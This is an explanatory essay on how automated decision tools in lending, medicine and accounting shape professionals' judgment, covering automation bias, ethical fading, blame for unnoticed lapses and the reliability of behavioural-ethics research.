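# How automated decision tools affect professional judgment and ethical oversight

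## Decision tools and the professionals who answer for them

A decision tool is software that scores, flags, ranks or recommends in cases for which a professional is responsible. Some tools apply fixed rules that managers wrote. Others are machine-learning models that find patterns in past cases, or language models that write a first draft. Lenders, hospitals, audit firms, recruiters, schools and public offices use them, and a trained person usually still makes the decision or at least signs it. Employers and regulators expect that person to catch the tool's mistakes. Researchers in psychology, law and accounting have studied how well this works. Some of their research is on ethics, specifically how well-meaning people come to treat someone unfairly or sign something they never checked, and the tool's role in this.

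Consumer lending in Germany is a simple example. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts, including bank staff, debt counsellors and people from the financial regulator, about loans of up to roughly one million euros. A customer applies online or at a branch. The bank's software combines the bank's own data on income, spending and account history with a credit bureau score, usually from Schufa, and shows the result as a traffic light. Front-desk staff should generally approve the loan if the light is green and reject it if the light is red. If it is yellow, the file goes to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software. The software follows fixed rules, although some staff who use it call it AI.

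One adviser told the researchers about a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance pay would comfortably support the household until then. No existing rating system could account for this, so with no current income on record, the recommendation would always be negative.

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing that file and the tool recommends declining the loan. Working out what the severance agreement is worth takes professional judgment, meaning a trained person's decision in a case that rules do not settle, and for which others can hold that person to account. The officer is also the reviewer, the person whom the bank expects to check the tool's output and who can, at least formally, change it. Approving the loan anyway would be an override, a reviewer's decision to depart from the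 tool's recommendation. The officer can consider the severance pay only if they know about it. Another banker pointed out that online application forms often have no free-text field, so the bank may never learn a fact that the form does not cover.

### Four arrangements of tool and professional

What the officer can do for this applicant depends on where in the work the tool sits.

Some tools only flag cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist still has the whole scan and makes the diagnosis. The flags affect where the radiologist looks first and, on a busy night, perhaps where they stop looking.

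Other tools recommend an outcome, as the German traffic light does. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese small-business lender that gives its officers more discretion. A machine-learning model uses over 20,000 variables to produce a report that recommends approval or denial, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who reads the report before interviewing the applicant online for about half an hour. The officer then makes the final decision on all of those points and writes down the reasons.

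A tool can also accept or reject cases itself, with a professional reviewing only those that draw a complaint. The EU's new consumer credit directive presupposes a similar arrangement. According to the European Parliament's summary, a consumer whose creditworthiness a lender assesses by automated processing should have the right to obtain human intervention. Member states must apply the directive's measures from 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The professional then sees only the small share of cases in which someone knew they could ask for a review and did so, and each case arrives with a decision already attached.

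In the last arrangement, the tool drafts work that a professional signs, such as a radiology report, an audit memo or a letter of reasons. The professional must decide whether to sign a finished text, perhaps without seeing the evidence behind it, and the text may quote sources that do not support it. The *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) from CCAB, the committee that speaks for the UK's accountancy bodies, warns accountants against "recklessly" associating themselves with AI output that they have not adequately validated, and calls for scrupulous checking of the sources that an AI tool quotes. Proper checking can take up much of the time that the draft saved.

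Workplaces mix these arrangements, and actual practice may differ from the official one. If an officer accepts every red light without opening the file, a tool meant only to recommend is in effect making the decisions.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of one's own checking, even when contrary evidence is at hand. A commission error is following a tool's wrong recommendation, as when an officer declines, despite the severance agreement in the file, because the screen shows red. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the CT software highlights nothing and the radiologist overlooks a small bleed. The two are harder to tell apart when a tool gives a verdict on every case, because an officer who accepts a wrong green light has both followed bad advice and missed a problem that the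 screen did not flag.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds of error well before the present generation of AI. They also cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI favourably. Annotators have no duty to an applicant or a patient, so the result does not apply directly to professionals such as loan officers. But it does show that reliance can depend on practical details such as how much work a correction takes.

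People also err by discounting a tool's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called algorithm aversion. One officer at the Chinese lender told Chen and colleagues that ten years' experience gave the officers better judgment than the model. To measure aversion, the researchers looked for loans where an officer had asked for hard financial information that the model had already processed, and for complex loans, where the model should have an advantage. Officers added less profit on these loans. The measure is debatable, since careful officers also ask for documents again.

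No one can therefore judge an override without knowing how it turned out and why the reviewer made it. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They calculated an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the model. Most of the difference arose because officers lent more than the model recommended. They also charged lower interest and lent for longer. The average gain was about 0.2% of the sum lent, with a standard deviation of about 6%, so some decisions did much better than the model and others much worse. The comparison also rests on assumptions, chiefly that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the model's terms. Costello, Down and Mehta had stronger evidence from a randomised field experiment with 428 lenders, some of whom had discretion to adjust a machine-generated credit assessment.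 On average, credit risk fell more for the lenders with this discretion.

These figures measure what the lender gained. An override can make money and still wrong the applicant.

### When a mistake is also an ethical lapse

A mistake becomes an ethical lapse when the professional fails to meet a duty owed to someone, and the outcome alone does not show whether that happened. Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's severance agreement, confirms his pension date and approves the loan, and the applicant then gambles the money away. The bank has lost money, but the officer has failed nobody. If the officer instead declines the loan within twenty seconds, without opening the file, that is a lapse even if the applicant would have defaulted, because the officer owed him a proper look at his circumstances.

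The duty in that example is care. Another German adviser's complaint about credit departments concerns fairness. A business looks sound, but a colleague remembers another firm's default in the same sector and wants to turn it down. No tool is involved here, and the adviser's point was that a machine would not be influenced by such a memory. Honesty matters when someone writes up the decision. The Chinese lender requires its officers to document their reasons, and an officer who pastes in the model's reasons as a personal assessment misleads whoever reads the file later. Independence suffers when the reviewer has a stake in the answer, as an auditor who is anxious to keep a client might.

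Accountants have gone furthest in writing down such duties for work with automated tools. IESBA (2026), the board that sets the profession's international code of ethics, lists integrity, objectivity, professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour as the fundamental principles, and holds accountants responsible for their judgments whatever the level of automation. ICAS's *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI* explains that the 2025 edition of the code names automation bias as something that can impair objectivity. CCAB's draft likewise places undue reliance on automated output under the duty of objectivity. On that reading, an accountant who relies too heavily on a tool has breached a duty even if every figure is right. This standard is demanding because people often do not notice when they are relying on a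 tool too much.

### Unnoticed, half-noticed and deliberate

An unintended ethical lapse occurs when someone breaks a standard they hold without noticing. For example, an officer who believes that every applicant deserves a fair reading may see "decline" on the screen late on a busy afternoon, skim the file, and notice nothing against the recommendation. If asked that evening, the officer would say in good faith that they had checked the file.

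A half-noticed lapse is different because the person benefits from looking away. For example, a loan officer who has approved fewer loans than colleagues this month wants to approve a pleasant applicant, although the model recommends denial. The officer feels briefly uneasy but does not ask the one question whose answer might rule out the loan. In a deliberate lapse, an employee helping a customer with the form enters an income that both know to be false so that the model will approve the application.

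Files and loan books do not record states of mind, and even the person concerned has difficulty telling what went unnoticed from what was half-noticed. Ethics Unwrapped's *Human Mind Traps* (2026), a teaching resource from the University of Texas, defines self-serving bias as the tendency to process information in ways that advance one's perceived interest, and adds that it can work entirely unconsciously.

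The remedies differ, though, as a change at the Chinese lender suggests. Chen and colleagues had found that officers added less value when they trailed their colleagues in approvals, shared a home town with the borrower, or were probably tired (at peak hours and around national holidays). On 1 July 2024 the company began to count the quality of past loans explicitly in its officers' evaluations. After that, the harm associated with targets and personal ties shrank, while the harm associated with fatigue and algorithm aversion grew. This before-and-after comparison covered only one firm, measured value by profit, and did not directly test what the officers were aware of. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if incentives help officers who are partly aware of the problem but do little for those too tired to notice it.

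### Why so much rests on a human check

The severance case shows most plainly why a person should stay in the process, because designers choose a tool's inputs in advance and those inputs miss relevant facts about some people's lives. Züger and colleagues heard of parents on parental leave who got a home loan because an employee did everything by hand instead of using the software. Lenders can also have commercial reasons for keeping people involved. The Chinese company ran a fully automated system from 2021 to mid-2023 and then brought officers back, partly because a 24% cap on interest rates had limited how much the model could charge for risk, and partly because the company wanted customers whom financial data describe poorly.

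Human involvement also matters for accountability, because someone has to explain the decision to the applicant and answer to the regulator. People also tend to trust a process more at first when a human takes part. European law builds on these ideas. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts purely automated decisions about individuals, and the AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems.

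All of this assumes that the reviewer actually checks the decision. Züger and colleagues report that the data protection rule has led organisations to add people to automated processes as a formality, because any human involvement seemed to exempt the decision from the restriction. The European Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about Schufa scores, ruling that a decision still counts as automated if the human "draws strongly" on the software's output. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which reviewers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Unintended lapses are a particular problem for such a system because the reviewers who commit them believe that the check took place.

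There are four competing views on whether decision tools hide, multiply or reduce unintended lapses. The first is that tools hide the ethical side of a decision by making a choice about how to treat a person look like a technical matter, which psychologists call ethical fading. The second is that tools multiply lapses, because people check less when they have a recommendation, and the same fault is then repeated in every file the tool handles. Defenders of the tools reply that human judgment was already careless and prejudiced, and that consistent criteria and a written record reduce lapses or at least expose them. The fourth view blames organisations that make people responsible for a review but deny them the time or authority to do it.

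## The view that tools hide ethical questions from their users

On this view, a decision tool changes what professionals think they are deciding. A loan officer who meets the couple with the severance agreement will almost certainly see that they deserve a fair hearing. An officer who sees a red light and a probability of default treats the case as a question about risk and answers it competently, with a clear conscience. This officer never weighs fairness against profit because the question of fairness never comes up.

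The argument comes from behavioural ethics, a branch of psychology that studies what people do when a decision has an ethical side. Most of its experiments involve no software, so the case against decision tools depends on how well the findings apply to people who use them.

### Acting against one's own standards

Bounded ethicality is the claim that ordinary limits of attention and self-perception lead people to act against their own ethical standards without noticing. The term goes back to Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005), in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, and echoes Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people with limited time and mental capacity make predictable errors in pursuing their goals. An officer who sees nothing wrong with refusing applications without reading them may be a bad officer, but is not an example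 of bounded ethicality, because the refusals don't violate the officer's own standards.

Credit for shared work is a simple case. When researchers ask group members what percentage of the work they each did, the answers typically total well over 100, as the philosopher von Kriegstein notes in *The Radical Behavioral Challenge and Wide-Scope Obligations in Business*. Members who claim what they sincerely think is a fair share will therefore take too much. People also judge their own conduct leniently. In a study described in an excerpt from Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's *Blind Spots*, participants who had divided a resource unfairly found this less objectionable than participants who watched someone else do it.

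People also predict their own conduct badly. Ethical Systems' *Decision Making*, a research guide that Tenbrunsel and Bazerman oversee, describes a study of how young women respond to sexually harassing questions in a job interview. Most predicted that they would refuse to answer, but when women were actually asked the questions, all of them answered. They did nothing wrong by answering, so the study is evidence only about prediction. But employers rely on such predictions when they assume that reviewers who promise to overrule unfair recommendations will do so.

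Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, explain the gap between people's principles and their behavior by dividing a decision into three phases. Beforehand, people think about their principles and expect to follow them. During the decision, they focus on practical concerns instead. Afterwards, they think about their principles again and remember behaving better than they did. If this is right, reviewers who are asked how carefully they check will give sincere but inaccurate answers.

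### How the ethical side drops out of view

Ethical fading occurs when people lose sight of the ethical side of a decision, so the decision looks purely technical or commercial. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, list four enablers. The first is euphemism, such as "earnings management" for manipulating the accounts. The second is the slippery slope, in which each step is so small that people don't notice its moral significance, and repetition dulls their reaction further. The third is error about causes, in which people misjudge what caused a harm and underestimate their own part in it. The fourth is the limited way people represent themselves, seeing the situation from their own side and losing sight of everyone else's.

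The standard illustration is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank tended to leak and catch fire in rear-end collisions. Ford's engineers had found the danger in crash tests before production. According to *Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011), the company put dollar amounts on a redesign, lawsuits and lives, and concluded that paying off lawsuits would cost less than the repair. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few if any of the executives thought they were making an unethical choice, because the calculation had turned it into a business decision. That calculation is the closest example in the older literature to a decision tool, since it was a formal procedure that turned a human problem into a number.

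However, a quotation in the same article weakens the example. A Ford official said that anyone who took the problem to Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice-president, would have been fired. People who keep quiet for fear of dismissal already know there is a problem. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's reading may fit the executives but not the staff below them, and no one can now check what the executives were thinking.

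A similar doubt applies to the trader whom Rees and colleagues quote on Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was a fraud. The trader's colleagues knew that such steady returns were statistically impossible, and wondered how Madoff did it. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," the trader said. Rees and colleagues present this as unintended, but it sounds half-noticed, because the question came up and people put it aside. Tenbrunsel and Messick's original account had the same ambiguity, since they described fading as self-deception that serves self-interest.

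Better evidence comes from experiments that change only how a choice is presented. Rees and colleagues cite studies in which people were less generous in a "Wall Street" game than in a "community" game with identical payoffs. In an experiment by Kern and Chugh, negotiators who stood to lose something were more likely to lie and to seek inside information than those who stood to gain, but only under time pressure, which many reviewers also face. People who lie deliberately should still do so when they have more time to think, so this result favours the idea that some lapses happen automatically.

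Some findings separate the explanations less clearly. Negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their information more often than those who could win $1. Rees and colleagues suggest that the larger prize may have distracted negotiators from the ethical side of the decision. But it may also have made lying worthwhile, which would lead to the same behaviour.

### What a compliance system did to the decision

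Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiments on sanctioning systems, published in 1999, tested fading more directly. Participants played plant managers deciding how much to run pollution-control equipment, which was expensive but protected public health and the environment. The managers also had an agreement to keep. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel explain in their newspaper article *Stumbling into bad behavior* that some participants expected a modest fine for breaking the agreement, while others expected no penalty. Those who expected a fine cheated more, the opposite of what an economist would predict.

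Participants treated the choice as an ethical dilemma when there was no penalty and as a financial decision when there was one, which seems to explain the result. Ethical Systems describes it as if people had off-loaded their moral responsibility onto the compliance system.

Sooy's (2016) doctoral dissertation in accounting, *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, sets out the theory behind this. A fine has a signalling effect because it suggests that other people do not comply voluntarily and that the decision is about costs. It also has a processing effect, in that someone who is already calculating costs will comply if the fine is large enough. A weak fine therefore gives the worst result, since it removes the ethical motive without supplying an adequate financial one. A strong fine can still raise compliance, but for financial rather than ethical reasons.

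Sooy's own experiment had 480 participants, who worked through an adapted version of the pollution scenario or one about disclosing bad news before a share offering. All of them faced possible sanctions, so the experiment did not repeat the original comparison between a fine and no fine. Sooy varied the size of the fine, whether the manager or the firm would pay it, and whether the settlement required an admission of fault. When the manager was the target, requiring an admission of fault led more participants to see an ethical choice than a fine alone did, and participants complied more often and more fully. Penalties on the firm also made participants more likely to see an ethical choice, but requiring the firm to admit fault had no further effect.

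When the settlement stayed private, an admission of fault still led more people to see the ethical side, but it did not increase compliance. Seeing an ethical question is evidently not enough to make people act on it. Participants who worried about financial costs were more likely to comply but less likely to do more than the legal minimum.

An employer who wants staff to check a tool's output might add a mandatory "reviewed" box and a small penalty for leaving it blank. By analogy with these experiments, reviewers could start to treat ticking the box as the task. This inference is drawn from pollution scenarios, and a box differs from a fine in many ways. Sooy's results also suggest that the effect depends heavily on the design. A record that publicly attaches a name to a wrongful refusal may keep reviewers thinking about the ethics of their decisions where a small fine would not.

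### Not seeing what it pays to miss, and harm at one remove

Motivated blindness is the tendency to overlook unethical behaviour when it is against one's interest to notice it. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave top ratings to poor mortgage securities while the companies they rated paid their fees. They add that knowing about a conflict of interest does not necessarily reduce its effect. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process moral seduction, and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them.

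The name covers different states of mind. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman said of leaders who miss a looming disaster that "they don't want to see, they can't see". Someone who doesn't want to see a problem is still partly aware of it, unlike someone who can't see it. A 2010 experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, which von Kriegstein describes, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Participants, including professional accountants, assessed the same information about a company as either the buyer's auditor or the seller's. They reached conclusions that favoured their own side, even with strong incentives to be objective. If they had merely been ignoring unfavourable information for gain, those incentives should have led them to consider it.

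People also judge harm more mildly when it passes through an intermediary, which Bazerman and Tenbrunsel call indirect blindness. In one experiment, Bazerman and his colleagues asked people to judge a pharmaceutical company that made a cancer drug for $2.50 a pill and sold it for $3. One group read that the company raised the price to $9. Another read that it sold the rights to a smaller firm, which then charged $15. The first group judged the company more harshly, although patients paid less in that version. When a third group read both versions side by side, they judged selling the rights less ethical. The leniency therefore depends on not seeing the two cases together, and doesn't reflect a settled view that intermediaries reduce responsibility.

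### From the laboratory to the screen

Proponents of the first view think a decision tool can trigger several of these mechanisms at once. The evidence for each mechanism is different.

When a score replaces a person's story, an officer who never learns of the severance agreement lacks information that even the most conscientious reviewer would need. The narrower claim about fading is that, even with the agreement in the file, the score makes "is the risk above the line?" look like the whole question, so the officer stops reading once it is answered. This claim is supported only by analogy with the renamed games and the sanction experiments. A direct test would give officers identical files with and without a score and ask them afterwards what kind of decision they had made.

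Labels may hide ethical questions in a similar way. Suppose a benefits office uses software to look for fraud, and an official receives a "high-risk flag" on a claimant. An official who said "I think this woman is lying" would need grounds and would have to hear her side, but one who passes on a flag seems obliged only to process it. Tenbrunsel and Messick's list includes euphemism, though extending it to the vocabulary of tools is an inference. The neutral word can also be useful, because a flag is weaker than an accusation, and an official who remembers this may treat the claimant more fairly. But if the office stops her payments because of the flag, it acts as if the accusation were proven.

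A recommendation also turns a choice into a default. Instead of deciding what to do, the officer now decides whether to depart from the recommendation on the screen, and doing nothing does not look like an act. The annotation experiment in the *International AI Safety Report* tested part of this with AI suggestions and found that people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took more effort. But it measured reliance, so it cannot show whether anyone lost sight of an ethical question. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) makes a stronger claim about the long run, that ready-made recommendations leave professionals little occasion to work through an ethical problem, so experienced people lose the skill and beginners never acquire it. The paper calls this "ethical deskilling". It bases the claim on Aristotle's account of practical experience and offers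 no measurements. The claim is plausible for an officer who handles only green and red lights, but less so for the analyst who gets the yellow ones and has to think about every file.

Finally, a vendor often stands between the decision and the person it harms. Some evidence about the effects of this distance comes from people who make the tools. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, cites research by Widder and Nafus on software engineers who saw the ethical consequences of their work as too far away, many steps down the "AI supply chain". Engineers who did see a problem at a nearby stage often lacked the power to fix it. For users, the drug-price experiment suggests that a bank may feel less responsible for a refusal based on a credit bureau's score than for one its own staff worked out. Experiments that let people delegate a die-roll report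 to a machine test a related kind of distance. No one may then take responsibility for a harm, because the engineer thinks the bank decides while the bank attributes the decision to the score. The reviewer may still be blamed, as Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" implies.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) directly tested how AI advice affects moral judgment, and its results only partly fit the first view. AI recommendations that came with reasons swayed people's moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other humans did. Recommendations without reasons, which are closer to a bare score or traffic light, had less influence. Many participants mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority, citing its access to humanity's ethical norms and its freedom from emotional bias. They saw the ethical question, because the experiment presented it openly, and they let the AI help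 answer it. This is a separate risk from fading, and it may grow as tools come to write fluent explanations.

The argument also needs a comparison with decisions made without software, which its proponents seldom provide. Ford lost sight of the ethical questions without using machine learning, and a paper form with six boxes can narrow a decision as thoroughly as a screen. Software can spread the effect more widely, because one designer's choice of fields and labels shapes how thousands of officers see their cases. The experiments on fading do not settle whether those officers would have seen more without it.

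### How far to trust the research

Behavioural ethics has had serious problems with research integrity. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people give more truthful information if they sign a form before filling it in rather than after. In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the result. The following year independent researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in the 2012 paper's field experiment with a car insurer, and the journal retracted the paper. The independent researchers later questioned the data in several papers Francesca Gino co-authored, including a laboratory experiment in the 2012 paper. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the allegations. Ethical Systems now attaches a warning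 to her book, noting that several of her publications are "retracted or under review".

Signing at the top of a form was supposed to counter ethical fading by bringing ethics to mind just before the moment of temptation. A 2018 replication across many laboratories also failed to confirm a well-known finding that recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating. An employer who puts a fairness pledge at the top of the review screen therefore has little reason to expect much from it.

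The findings against Gino also cast doubt on some of the evidence for the first view. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel support the slippery slope with an experiment in which "auditors" approved other people's estimates of the money in a jar. Gino ran that study with Bazerman, so the claim needs confirmation from researchers unconnected with her. Rees and colleagues also take an exercise about recommending a Madoff-like fund from a paper she co-wrote. The findings do not affect Tenbrunsel and Messick's sanction experiments, the drug-price experiment, Kern and Chugh's work on time pressure or the 2010 experiment with accountants, because she was not an author of any of them.

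The findings on bounded ethicality may be wrong, or may hold only in the scenarios researchers tested. Von Kriegstein warns that many are disputed, and that one critic, Koehn, thinks the entire research programme is misguided. Implicit bias is the clearest example of a disputed finding. Researchers who followed Chugh and colleagues often cite it as a form of bounded ethicality, but meta-analyses have cast serious doubt on whether the usual measures of it predict behaviour, and people's scores vary from one test to the next. Von Kriegstein also points out that bias comes in degrees and is rarely the sole cause of what someone does. It seems reasonable to accept that framing, haste and distance can make people overlook ethical questions. How often this happens to trained professionals using a decision tool is much less certain, and the laboratory studies provide no usable estimate.

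### Whether people are to blame for what they did not see

If an officer really could not see the lapse, a sceptic can argue that the officer had no duty to avoid it. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. The sceptic applies this principle to bounded ethicality: if auditors are psychologically unable to be unbiased, they have no duty to be unbiased, and if loan officers are unable to be fair, they have no duty to be fair. Kim, Monge and Strudler named this argument the Radical Behavioral Challenge in a 2015 paper.

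Their answer, as von Kriegstein reports it, is to redefine "can" as what a rational person could do when acting out of respect for the moral law and within the laws of nature. Such a person could assess an applicant impartially, so the real officer still has a duty to do so, whatever his or her limitations. This definition is attractive because it gives the verdicts most people want. For example, a racist loan officer still has a duty to be impartial, even if he or she is too prejudiced to fulfil it.

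Von Kriegstein thinks that this answer has implausible consequences. He imagines Adelaida, who finds a bomb with 30 seconds left on the timer. To defuse it, she must enter the square root of (3,323,344 + 363,831) / 147,487. The answer is 5, but she has no calculator and cannot work it out in time. A perfectly rational agent could, yet surely Adelaida has not failed in a duty. Kim, Monge and Strudler would have to explain why their ideal agent lacks perfect arithmetic but has perfect impartiality, which is hard to do without assuming the conclusion. The ideal agent also has no biases to guard against, so the theory, taken literally, would imply that nobody has a duty to take precautions against bias. Kim, Monge and Strudler clearly do not believe this, since they say that knowing about bounded ethicality may create new duties to combat it.

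Von Kriegstein instead argues that the duty is rarely "produce an unbiased audit" and usually "if you do an audit, do an unbiased one". Philosophers call the second kind a wide-scope obligation, because a person can meet it in more than one way. Someone who can be impartial should be, someone who needs safeguards to be impartial should put them in place before starting, and someone who cannot be impartial even with safeguards should step aside. The sceptic's argument is then much weaker, since even a person who cannot see a particular lapse can usually do one of these things.

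One objection is that people who do not notice their lapses do not know that they need precautions. Von Kriegstein accepts that this may once have been an excuse, but argues that people ought to learn about such biases once that knowledge is available to those in their role. This now applies to accountants and automation bias, which their international code of ethics names. Another objection is that an officer may not be able to afford to step aside. He replies that this sacrifice, however painful, differs from an unnoticed bias because the officer knows about it. That answers the philosophical point but does little to help an officer who needs the income. Von Kriegstein also assigns much of the duty to institutions, because individuals cannot guard against unnoticed biases entirely on their own. For example, small gifts from drug companies influence doctors' prescriptions without their knowing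 it. Telling each doctor to try harder would achieve little, so medical associations should write rules that take the influence into account.

A reviewer would then place the blame earlier. An officer who skims a file late in the afternoon and sees nothing wrong may have been unable to do better at that moment. But the officer could have said at noon that nobody can read forty files in an afternoon, or refused to sign for unread files. If the bank ignored the warning, much of the responsibility passes to the bank. This reasoning does not excuse an officer who felt uneasy and chose not to ask, since that officer was able to ask. An employee who knowingly entered a false income has even less excuse.

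One of von Kriegstein's suggested precautions complicates the view that tools hide ethical questions. He writes that a loan officer who cannot trust a personal impression of an applicant may do best to follow a predetermined algorithm strictly. He compares this to measuring the lines in an optical illusion instead of staring harder at them. The same traffic light that hides the severance agreement from one officer may therefore keep another from turning down an applicant over an accent. Von Kriegstein adds that algorithms have serious ethical problems of their own and need continuous review.

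## The view that tools spread lapses because people check less

A loan officer can understand that a refusal raises a question of fairness and still turn down the wrong applicant because the screen showed red and the officer never read the file. People who hold the second view consider such failures of care the main danger of decision tools, since many people can pass along a mistake that none of them checks.

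The case for this view comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines and took many of its early examples from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, and pilots have an unusually strong interest in making such decisions correctly. Researchers have offered three explanations for why people don't check in such cases.

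### Why people stop checking

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists whose experiments in the 1990s shaped the field, explain automation bias as a mental shortcut. People tend to save mental effort by relying on a machine's alert, or its silence, instead of searching the evidence themselves. They can do this without believing that the machine is more accurate than they are.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of this view with 80 students. They kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of these required it. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average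 of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the monitor gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They did this even though they estimated the monitor's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%.

The students might not have looked at the gauges, or they might have looked and disbelieved them. To find out, Skitka gave people written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear plant. Each scenario gave a computer's recommendation, a conflicting gauge reading and the reliability of both. People no longer preferred the computer. They mostly followed the more reliable source, although in the car and nuclear scenarios they also leaned towards whichever source told them to act. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had acted before looking at the gauges.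 The scenarios were easier than real cases, though, because real files rarely state how far to trust an applicant's letter compared with the model's score.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute reduced checking to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people attend to the ones that need it and monitor the automated one less closely. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. On this account, a radiologist who studies the flagged regions of a scan and glances at the rest is dividing limited attention in a way that usually works.

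Competing tasks cannot fully explain automation bias, because it also appears when people have only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises earlier evidence that mental load matters more than the number of tasks, and that people trust a tool's output too readily when it is hard to verify. A credit score built from thousands of variables, for example, is very hard to verify.

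The remaining explanation is that people trust a tool more than its performance warrants. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why the aid might err still increased their trust in it. Good performance can also lead to misplaced trust, because people have little reason to keep looking for mistakes in a tool that is nearly always right. Skitka's data offer some support too, since students who thought the monitor made them more accurate, or took over some of their responsibility, made more errors of both kinds.

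These accounts overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey themselves wrote of "overtrust" as well as attention. Their predictions differ most clearly for an officer who has plenty of time and can see the severance agreement on the same screen as the red light. This officer should do well if the problem is shortcuts or divided attention, but may read the agreement and still decline the loan if the problem is trust.

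### Evidence not sought and evidence set aside

Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In weak automation bias, the person follows the tool without looking for contrary evidence that was within reach. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the tool anyway. Both definitions require that someone with the right expertise could have recognised the evidence with reasonable effort. If a bank gives an officer forty files to read in an afternoon, the evidence in them is not really accessible, and the officer's mistakes are not automation bias under either definition.

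Skitka's simulator illustrates weak bias. Evidence for strong bias has to show that people had already formed a different view. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in samples with and without AI help, and in 38 of 560 assisted estimates they replaced a sound assessment with a wrong one. In a game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, people saw a stranger's record and then decided whether to cooperate with the stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert made no significant difference.

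These results seem to conflict with Skitka's scenarios, in which people did not favour the computer once they had seen the other evidence, possibly because the scenarios set the computer against a gauge, while the later experiments set the AI against the participants' own judgment. People may trust their own judgment less than they trust an instrument. If so, strong bias should be most common in cases that no instrument can settle, where professional judgment matters most.

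In the 2003 Iraq war, the American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

### What makes each kind a moral failing

Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak bias as negligence. An officer who skips the file means no harm, but reading it is part of the job, and skipping it exposes the applicant to a risk that ordinary care would avoid. This is often an unintended ethical lapse, because an officer who never saw the severance agreement has nothing specific to feel uneasy about.

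Jovchevski and colleagues describe strong bias as epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own because of where it comes from. Their main objection concerns what a reviewer owes the person affected. Organisations keep people in high-stakes decisions so that somebody will weigh the reasons that apply to the particular case. A reviewer who says "there was evidence against the recommendation, but the system is usually right" has justified trusting the system but not refusing this applicant. They find an error made this way more morally troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority to decide, because the human was there to exercise judgment and did not.

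Jovchevski and colleagues also think that strong bias undermines the reviewer's autonomy. In their example, a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a long history of smoking. The radiologist knows that both are warning signs but discharges the patient because the software classed the nodule as benign, and so acts against a belief that he or she still holds. They admit that this argument is weaker when the radiologist is unsure, since it is consistent to follow a source one trusts more than oneself. But they argue that someone who repeatedly gives up correct judgments for wrong ones, and never trusts the tool any less, is no longer responding properly to evidence.

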